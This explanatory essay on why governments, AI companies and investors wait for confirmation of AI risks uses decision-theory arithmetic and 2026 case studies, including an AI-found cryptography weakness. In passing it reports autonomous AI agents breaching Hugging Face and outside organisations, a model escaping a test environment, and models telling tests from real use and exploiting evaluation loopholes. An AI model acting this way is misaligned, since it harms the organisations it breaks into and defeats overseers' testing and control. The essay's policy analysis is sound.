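# Why institutions wait for confirmation before acting on expected but unverified AI risks

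## What counts as confirmation, and who waits for it

Government agencies, technology companies and investors often learn of a possible danger from artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone can establish whether it is real. For example, a safety test may give an ambiguous result, a document may leak, or a well-known researcher may make an alarming forecast. Institutions commonly take little visible action until someone settles the matter. They wait for several reasons, and waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right decision.

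A **signal** is information that makes a danger more likely to be real without settling whether it is. **Confirmation** is evidence that the institution concerned accepts as settling that question, so what counts as confirmation depends on who is waiting. A test result can satisfy the engineers who ran it but not a court. An **evidence threshold** is the strength of evidence that a person, law or policy requires before a given action. Thresholds vary by action, so an agency may reasonably request documents because of a rumour but require much stronger evidence before it imposes a fine. A **false alarm** is acting on a danger that turns out not to be real, and a **miss** is failing to act on one that turns out to be real.

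Take a smoke detector in a kitchen. Particles in the air are the signal, and the detector's setting fixes the evidence threshold for sounding the alarm. Someone who walks in and sees flames has confirmation. Burnt toast produces a false alarm; a smouldering sofa that never sets off the siren is a miss. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, a short paper on evolutionary medicine, compares the costs. If a response gives complete protection, it costs the same whether or not the danger is there. Doing nothing is free when there is no danger and potentially catastrophic when there is. Where responses are cheap and misses ruinous, a well-adjusted system will therefore give many false alarms. (Nesse also works out the probability at which responding starts to pay, the break-even calculation that any defence of waiting has to meet.)

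False alarms also do damage that this arithmetic leaves out. According to a 2015 fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), 46% of smoke alarms that were present at a home fire but did not operate had missing or disconnected batteries, and nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnecting them. Cooking is the usual cause of nuisance alarms, according to UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals*. Setting a detector to catch every fire can therefore lead a household to disable it.

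Moving the threshold only trades false alarms against misses, whereas better evidence can reduce both. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a system tells signal from noise, and the criterion is how readily it sounds an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which people used one of two alarm systems to help them spot faulty products, which made up half of the total. Both systems had the same neutral criterion. The more sensitive one was right in 90% of its alarms and 90% of its all-clears, the less sensitive one in 70% of each. Arguments about AI risk are often about where to put the threshold when the available tests are about as good as the less sensitive system, or worse.

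*Invisible Smoke*, a study of detector security, describes how smoke detectors in larger buildings signal a controller, which confirms the alarm before setting off sirens and sprinklers. Institutions that deal with AI have a similar confirmation step, but it is usually done by people asking other people for documents.

### Three kinds of unconfirmed risk

Some unconfirmed risks concern what an unreleased model can do. In March 2026, draft documents about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, turned up by accident in a public database. Anthropic then acknowledged that it was testing the model with early customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). The documents pointed to "unprecedented cybersecurity risks", according to Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026). Outsiders now knew that the model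 existed and that its developer thought it dangerous, but they could not check the danger because only Anthropic and the people it chose could run the tests that could settle the question. On 7 April, the company officially announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available (Fortune, 2026).

Other risks concern an incident that may have happened, or whose cause is unknown. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intrusion dated from 11 July, so Hugging Face waited about ten days for an answer, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in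 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. In a case like this the facts are already in somebody's logs, so confirmation depends on who holds the logs, whether they have looked, and whether they are willing to tell.

A forecast of a danger that does not yet exist is harder to confirm, because there are no logs and no model to test. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that ordinary people or even a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming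 year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who organises the lectures, had a similarly grim message, according to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster in 2027, a year without one would not refute it, and everybody wants to avoid the disaster that would confirm it. People can instead look for things that should already be true if the forecast is sound. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is one contribution to a wider dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs. It quotes a history of research on global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted the damage before they detected it and went looking because of the prediction. A forecast can therefore lead to the evidence that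 confirms it, provided that somebody takes it seriously enough to fund the search.

### Disbelief, inaction and private action

When an institution has done nothing visible about a signal, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't believe the signal, believes it but isn't acting, or is acting privately.

Disbelief in a warning should be explained by how people weigh evidence, including the source's record, the number of earlier false alarms and what they already expected. It is not necessarily careless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is a survey of the science by 96 experts, which governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support. It records that experts interpret the same evidence on large-scale hacking, biological attacks and loss of control differently, with some placing the dangers decades away and others within a few years.

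Whether an institution acts on a risk it believes in depends on its costs, powers and incentives. In the second edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a company which delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties. Such incentives, they write, "persist even when evidence is available", so more proof does not help much. Waiting can also be a deliberate policy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it defers some risks that could arise only from capability gains not yet on the horizon. It expects to foresee them in time as long as safety research speeds up in parallel. Whether this policy is sound depends on whether the research does speed up.

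When an institution acts privately, its silence is what needs explaining. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses behind the encryption alarm of late 2026, they told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). Regulators also act privately. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about incidents in the summer of 2026. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a conference in Dublin that October. Until then, anyone judging the Office only by its public record would have thought it was doing nothing.

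Confusing these cases leads to the wrong remedy. Another study may persuade an agency that doubts the danger, but it will do little to sway a company that already accepts the danger and fears its competitors. Different cases can also occur within the same organisation, where the engineers may believe a warning that the board has never heard.

### What each institution can know and do

Regulators get most of their information from companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and proposed whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. Regulators' powers are considerable by comparison. They can demand documents, and in the EU they can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

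The AI Office's first big case gives some idea of what such a body treats as confirmation. After judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, the Office requested information about the Hugging Face attack and a second set of incidents, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December 2026 and that formal investigations were possible that month. Yet OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, so nobody doubted that the attack had happened. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had raised one open legal question in October, which was whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from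 a test environment at all. For a regulator, then, confirmation probably means proof of a breach that would survive a challenge in court, and that can arrive long after everyone accepts the facts.

Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to draw on modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harm. A government that took this view could treat a danger as established before it harmed anyone, but it would still need a law allowing it to act on that finding.

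AI companies know the most and can act fastest. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers can see information that outsiders usually cannot, including training data, safety problems found during development, internal test results, and internal systems more capable than any on sale. Companies can also delay a release, restrict access or add safeguards. They confirm a suspected capability through their own testing, but this can miss dangerous capabilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

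Companies do not always wait for a positive result. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a fairly modest step, since the models still went on sale, and it does not show that the same doubt would have been enough to stop a release.

After an incident, the company involved knows more than anyone else, so others have to wait for it to share what it knows. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives had called on OpenAI to release more details after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished a review with outside advisers. Its president, Greg Brockman, did not answer journalists' questions and said that the company was still investigating. A careful review is a good reason to delay publication, but outsiders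 could not judge how much of the delay the review required.

Investors know the least about the technology and need the least proof before they act. They see leaks, news reports and company statements. They can sell a share within minutes and buy it back the next day, so a wrong guess loses them money but doesn't commit them to anything. On 27 March 2026, the morning after the Mythos story broke, shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks opened more than 4% lower, Wallstreetcn reported. No outsider had tested the model. Share prices can move with investors' **credence**, the probability they give to a claim, before the claim is settled. An official statement from a company or government is probably the nearest thing investors have to confirmation, but they don't have to wait for it. Wallstreetcn attributed the fall to fears that AI would disrupt the cybersecurity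 business, so the sellers may not have been worried about the danger to the public from a wave of hacking.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the hardest version of the problem because their measures are slow to adopt and slow to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this the **evidence dilemma**. AI capabilities can advance suddenly, so policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. Early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities improve suddenly.

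The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma and puts the danger of acting too early more strongly. Bengio and colleagues now warn of interventions that are "ineffective or even harmful", and of entrenching the ineffective ones. One of their examples suggests how this can happen. Some rules use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide whether it needs close attention. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so these rules may now rely on the wrong quantity.

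This is a different kind of loss from the one in Nesse's table, where the response always works and is wasted only when there is no danger. A government can be right about the danger and still adopt a rule that does nothing to reduce it. Similarly, Google DeepMind thinks its own precautions are more likely to be counterproductive because they rest on limited evidence, but it concludes that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe.

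The 2025 report faced the dilemma before it was published. After its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results in which a new model, o3, beat all earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note saying that the results could have profound implications for AI risks, but that there was as yet no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. The field kept advancing too quickly for the annual schedule, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing an update between editions.

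Neither edition recommends a policy. The first mentions early-warning systems and risk management frameworks that may ease the dilemma. Some of these trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Both editions leave it to governments to decide how strong the evidence should be before they act.

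## The encryption alarm of November and December 2026

In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had secretly broken RSA-2048, an encryption method that helps protect online banking and much of the web. No AI company or government has confirmed this. But two AI companies had found real weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and had told the US government long before telling the public. For several weeks, people had to decide what to do about a danger that only a few insiders could check.

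RSA is a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The published key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who could work out the primes could read the messages. In RSA-2048 that product is 2,048 binary digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography does a similar job with different mathematics. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both. Post-quantum cryptography consists of replacements that run on ordinary computers but should withstand a quantum one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet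 company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

### Two weeks of rumour

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers mathematical results about lattices. The date comes from the first statement of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Martin dates the start of the rumours to about the same time, so some of them may have come from people who had seen the lattice results or heard about them. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA. Others claimed on social media that AI had broken RSA.

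The journal *Nature* ran a story on 26 November about a possible breakthrough. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that there was also talk of AI models being close to settling P versus NP. This problem asks, roughly, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Encryption depends on problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. But Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even a proof that P equals NP would endanger encryption only if the resulting methods were fast enough to use.

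Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to a placeholder on the website of the review group, CIRG, for a statement it had not yet published. CIRG had 21 members, from institutions including MIT and Stanford, and offered advice on "how to disclose a break". Elon Musk then wrote that he too had heard from a few people that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). On the Sunday, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

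Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) announced on Monday 30 November that its cryptographers were examining the claim about RSA-2048. It would give no further assessment until they had finished, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). The review was a sensible response to a weak signal and took little effort. But BSI had opened it because of Musk's statement, according to EconoTimes' *Germany’s BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026), so it gave nobody a new reason to believe him. Many readers probably missed this. Tangermann's headline said the agency was warning that RSA "may have been cracked", although the article mentioned only a review.

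### The lattice result

Anthropic published four papers that same Monday, with results found by an internal research version of its Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

The attack matters in theory because of how its running time grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are built from structured blocks of size n. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial, growing as n^O(log n), so security against a quantum computer rises much more slowly with block size than cryptographers had believed. In practice, the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so a speed-up that comes with growing n helps an attacker much less.

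CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That is about 10^301, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Previously known attacks would need vastly less computation, and even those are far out of practical reach. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by conventional computers. CIRG expected researchers to improve the new attack soon, but did not know whether they could ever make it efficient enough to break a real system. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems.

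The next day Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security firm Trail of Bits, agreed that the result did not break lattice-based cryptography. Most outsiders must have thought this settled the rumour, believing that experts had examined a secret discovery and found it harmless for now.

### Two government statements on one day

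On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a significant threat. It did not name the systems. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

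The NSA issued another statement the same day, this time with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office, saying that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Many readers thought the government was contradicting itself.

Both statements can be true. Replacing the cryptography in a large network takes years, and some hardware cannot be updated. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later. So a weakness that nobody can exploit this year can justify starting work this week. The NSA was also writing mainly for people who run classified and military systems, who have more to lose from a patient, well-funded attacker than most businesses do. But the agencies left readers to work this out. They also did not discuss the possibility of a narrower threat,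 which the word "widespread" left open.

It was also unclear whether they were talking about Anthropic's lattice papers. Two clues, both noticed at the time by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, suggested that they were not. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. A discovery that weakened only those standards would hardly have led the agency to hurry everyone towards them.

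That night eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

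### Guessing at the undisclosed weaknesses

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected outside experts' attempts to work out what the companies had found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be an attack by conventional computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, one such curve, was broken. He added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do. They may call a system broken if any attack beats its promised security, even an attack that nobody could carry out in practice. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

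The guidance is weak evidence for Valsorda's inference. It told operators to remove several methods common on the web and in cryptocurrencies, but the government had never approved them for national security systems, so the NSA had reason to list them anyway. Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA suggested a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet upgrade. That would be a strange recommendation if somebody had found a general way to break RSA.

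On 3 December UK officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery about cryptography in use and said that it posed "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The UK was the second government to confirm the discovery, though it too gave no details. The same day, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which was true of the public evidence.

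NIST did not comment until late that day. It said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, and it promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards, but it named no algorithms. Soghoian pointed out that NIST's statement of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice papers, which had not caused the alarm.

Anthropic wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI on Saturday 5 December that the two companies' researchers had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They still did not name the algorithms, so the public could not tell whether the weaknesses affected RSA-2048. The statement did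 confirm that an AI lab had found something important, as some people had inferred from the rumour.

### What the insiders did first

Insiders had been acting on the discovery for some time. The NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography, and all three had done so, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had stopped in October and Google in November. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, only one of whom gave the October date. If the account is right, officials and companies that appeared to be waiting for confirmation already had it or something close to it, and the government took the danger seriously enough to halt research at a leading company at least a month before it warned the public.

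Outsiders had only the rumour. BSI could do its own study of RSA-2048, but it could not inspect what an American company had found with an unreleased model. The review group had received the lattice results two weeks early and could assess them properly, but the public learned nothing from this about the other weaknesses. Cloudflare knew enough to be alarmed but could not explain why.

After the news became public, Anthropic and OpenAI planned to complete their own migrations by the end of June 2027, starting with the most important systems. They had previously expected the work to take several more years. The new schedule gave outsiders evidence of how serious the problem was beyond the companies' own statements. Moving that much faster takes a great deal of money and staff time, so the companies probably believed the weaknesses were serious. The June deadline also suggests that they did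 not expect attacks within weeks.

The NSA began to consider tighter control. Geo News reported that the agency might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and demand the first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a similar warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The pause also has a drawback, because researchers who stop looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about the next one.

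### Did anyone need confirmation?

The US government had been giving much the same advice for years. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (August 2023) advised organisations to prepare at once, because attackers could collect encrypted secrets now and decrypt them later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 2026, made the move to quantum-resistant encryption federal policy. Agencies had until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) noted that the NSA already had a deadline of 1 January for the systems it oversees.

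An organisation that had followed this advice did not need to know whether the rumour was true. It would already have listed where it used RSA and elliptic curves, bought equipment that could take new algorithms, and begun replacing the old ones. The threat from quantum computers was enough to justify these steps, which would also protect against the undisclosed weaknesses because the new standards rest on different mathematics. Even the lattice attack did not change the advice.

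Anthropic and OpenAI had access to the same public advice as everyone else, and they had planned to take several more years until they learned of the weaknesses. The old timetable depended on guesses about when someone would build a powerful quantum computer. An attack that runs on ordinary computers could arrive much sooner and with less warning. The discovery was therefore a reason to move faster, but people who did not know about it could not tell how much faster.

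Hurrying is also risky. Soghoian warned that rushed changes could take down important systems, and feared a scramble like the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug, but without the years of planning and testing. A hospital with a small technical staff, for example, would have to decide whether to replace its elliptic curves that winter or wait for its next equipment purchase. General advice to migrate would not answer that question. Knowing which algorithm was weak and how long an attack would take would help the hospital more than confirmation that a weakness existed.

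### Responsible disclosure or needless confusion

People who find a security flaw usually tell those who can fix it before they tell everyone else, so that attackers do not learn of it first. Before any of the announcements, the Chinese cryptographer Yu Yu told *Nature* that an AI company with a practical attack should follow a version of this rule: reveal that the attack exists, keep the details secret and give the world time to move to safe systems. The announcement of 2 December came close to this. Knodel argued more generally that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and blamed the panic on people who would not wait. She also found it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had fed the speculation just by announcing that it existed.

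Her case is strong for the lattice papers. After two weeks of private review, the public got the result and a sober assessment of it on the same day, and nobody was less safe in the meantime. Her case is weaker for the undisclosed weaknesses, which she did not discuss. An ordinary software flaw can stay secret while one company prepares a fix, which users then install. Here the fix already existed, and thousands of organisations had to install it themselves over several years. They could not use a grace period they did not know had begun. Her argument supports keeping the method of attack secret, but not keeping quiet for weeks about the fact that a problem exists.

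Secrecy about the algorithms is easier to defend. If the companies had denied in November that RSA was affected and said nothing about elliptic curves, everyone would have looked there. Naming the weak algorithm might have helped the hospital, but other AI labs would also have learned where to point their models.

Soghoian argued that the silence did damage. As he understood it, those who knew were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. The public had only hints from people who might or might not know anything, and confused the lattice papers with the private disclosures. Bitcoin fell sharply that week as investors tried to work out what was happening. Earlier openness would not have prevented all the damage, because the claims about RSA began before the government had said anything, and people on social media would have exaggerated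 an official warning too.

But some of the confusion was avoidable. The government announced on 2 December that companies had found weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not say until three days later that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. It is hard to see what an attacker who already knew of the announcement would have gained from learning this sooner.

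## When waiting for confirmation is rational

A bank that heard the RSA rumour in November 2026 could replace its encryption at once, wait for someone to confirm the rumour, or ignore it. The best choice depended on how likely the rumour was to be true, what replacing the encryption would cost, how much the bank could lose, and whether an attack might come before the rumour was confirmed or disproved. Simple algebra shows how these quantities trade off. The numbers have to come from elsewhere, but when two people disagree about whether to wait, the algebra helps them find which number they disagree about.

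### The break-even rule

Let p be the credence that a danger is real, C the cost of acting, and L the loss if a real danger meets no response. Assume for now that acting averts the whole loss. Anyone who acts pays C whether or not the danger is real. Anyone who does nothing loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L

If acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worthwhile if the institution thinks the loss is more than 10% likely. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%.

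Doctors reason in much the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung, where they want to be almost certain because the treatment is so toxic. Where malaria is common and there is no test, a fever is enough to justify treating a child, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

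The rule produces many false alarms, as a well-set smoke detector does. If the break-even point is 1%, acting at a credence of 2% is correct, even though there will be no danger in 98 of 100 such cases. The absence of danger is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the precaution was a mistake.

The break-even point also depends on how much of the loss acting would avert and on who bears it. If acting averts only half the loss, the break-even point doubles. A company that would bear a tenth of a loss of 1,000 has a break-even point of 10%, while society's is 1%. If the loss is thought to be 5% likely, the company can rationally do nothing, even though everyone else has good reason to want it to act.

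The rule is also less reliable when L is very large, because C/L becomes so small that any rumour of catastrophe seems to justify any expense. A credence of one in a million is usually guesswork, and drastic measures can have large hidden harms, including disasters of their own. The rule is more trustworthy at credences of a few per cent or more, where people can say what evidence supports their estimate.

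### Waiting for a test

Often the real choice is between acting now and acting later if a test finds the danger. Suppose that a perfect test is free but takes time, and let h be the chance that a real danger strikes before the test reports. If there is no danger, someone who waits pays nothing. If there is, they lose L with probability h, and otherwise they learn the truth in time and pay C. Waiting therefore costs p(hL + (1 − h)C) on average, while acting now costs C. Waiting is better when

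h < C(1 − p) / (p(L − C))

In the formula, waiting saves C when there is no danger, which has probability 1 − p, and adds a loss of L − C when a real danger strikes early, which has probability ph. The **value of waiting** is the average saving minus the average extra loss, and waiting is right as long as this value is positive.

Suppose the credence is 20%, acting costs 10, and h is the chance that waiting leads to the loss if the danger is real. Waiting is better than acting now if h is below about 44% when the loss is 100, or below about 4% when the loss is 1,000. Ignoring the danger permanently would be a mistake in both cases, because the credence is above the break-even point. But if h is 10%, waiting costs 3.8 on average when the loss is 100 and 21.8 when it is 1,000, compared with 10 for acting now.

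A longer test gives the danger more time to strike, so h grows with the length of the test. Suppose a real danger has a 1% chance of striking each month and would cause a loss of 1,000. Waiting is then worthwhile if the test takes up to four months, but not if it takes six. Two officials can therefore agree on how likely and how bad a danger is but disagree about waiting, because one expects the test to take longer.

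When the harm itself is the only thing that could confirm the danger, h is 1. Waiting is then the same as doing nothing, and the break-even rule applies. Forecasts of an AI takeover come close to this case, except where researchers can identify earlier warning signs.

Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. Anyone who was waiting for Germany's BSI to settle the RSA rumour could probably expect to learn very little, because the agency could not see what the AI companies had found.

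*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate exercise in which a planner must decide how far to cut emissions without knowing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The gain from waiting is proportional to how much the planner expects the variance of their estimate of this response to fall. The exercise then adds a penalty for irreversible damage during the delay, and a large enough penalty makes it better to act now. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, with little risk of sudden tipping.

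*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs similar tradeoffs for AI, using a model in which a developer can schedule a fixed period of safety research early or late. Stronger models may make later research more productive, and early findings may lose value as the models change. But postponing the research leaves the earlier stages of development less protected, and the research period has its own risks. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, doing it early is best. Postponing it is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have lost their value, and even then the lost protection may outweigh the gain.

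### Imperfect tests and rising costs

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no danger. If an institution initially assigns a 20% probability to the danger being real, a positive result raises that probability to 69% and a negative result lowers it to 2.7%.

With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, the break-even point is 10%, so a negative result is a good reason not to act. Waiting is still worthwhile, but only if h is below about 33%, compared with 44% for the perfect test. With a loss of 1,000, the break-even point is 1%, and even a negative result leaves the credence above it. Acting is then right whatever the result, so there is no reason to wait for the test, even if the result is due tomorrow.

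Medicine has a formal method for deciding when to wait for a test result before treating. Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold for treatment with two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats; if it is between the two, the doctor tests first; and if it is above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the method to patients in Uganda who had HIV and suspected tuberculosis. When a patient was very likely to have tuberculosis, the probability remained high enough to justify treatment even after a negative result, so the test could not change the decision.

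With the 90% test, the two thresholds are about 1.2% and 50% for a loss of 100, and about 0.1% and 8% for a loss of 1,000. These figures ignore the delay and expense of testing, which would narrow the range between the thresholds. When a danger is severe enough, a mediocre test is useful mainly to people who think the danger is unlikely. Someone who already puts the probability at 20% should act without testing unless a much better test is available.

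Delay can also make action more expensive. If an institution thinks a risk has a 20% chance of being real, and acting later would cost more than five times as much as acting now, waiting has the higher expected cost even if no harm can occur in the meantime, because a fifth of the later cost exceeds the full cost of acting now. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where a risk spreads exponentially, the costs of delay often multiply while those of early intervention only add up, so delay can be "orders of magnitude costlier". This argument is strong for software that copies itself between machines, but much weaker for harms that grow slowly. Delay can also make action cheaper, as tools improve and suppliers catch up.

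### How far a rumour should move belief

All these calculations start from a credence, and a rumour should change it. The size of the change depends on the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the rumour is if the danger is real than if it is not. If a certain kind of rumour circulates half the time when the danger is real and a tenth of the time when it is not, its likelihood ratio is 5.

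The calculation is easiest in odds. A credence of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 5 multiplies the first number by 5, giving 5 to 49, or about 9%. Such a signal is rather weak, but a second, independent signal of the same strength raises the odds to 25 to 49, or about 34%.

The signals have to be independent, though. Someone who repeats the first rumour would do so whether or not it was true, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence stays at 9%. Ten thousand posts that trace back to one leak count as one signal, as did Musk's post and the BSI review it prompted. If two sources partly overlap, the second should count for something, but less than an independent one.

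The difficult part is estimating how often such a signal appears when nothing is wrong. People often make false claims to have broken famous ciphers, so an anonymous claim about RSA is weak evidence. Expensive behaviour, such as the faster migrations at Anthropic and OpenAI, is usually stronger evidence.

A year without disaster is also evidence that a risk is low, but usually weak evidence. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone evenly divided between two theories: that each new weapon the West sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and that it carries none. After three deliveries and no strike, that person's confidence in the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. Many people would instead say that the worriers had been wrong three times. Alexander compares them to a patient who takes ever larger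 doses of an experimental drug, laughs at the doctor's warning each time, and dies at 1,000 milligrams. A forecaster who had put the chance of disaster at 98% each time would deserve to lose credibility much faster than one who had put it at 2%.

### Counting confirmation before it arrives

A person's credence in a danger today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, each weighted by its probability. People are therefore inconsistent when they say they will take a danger seriously once there is proof but privately expect the proof to come.

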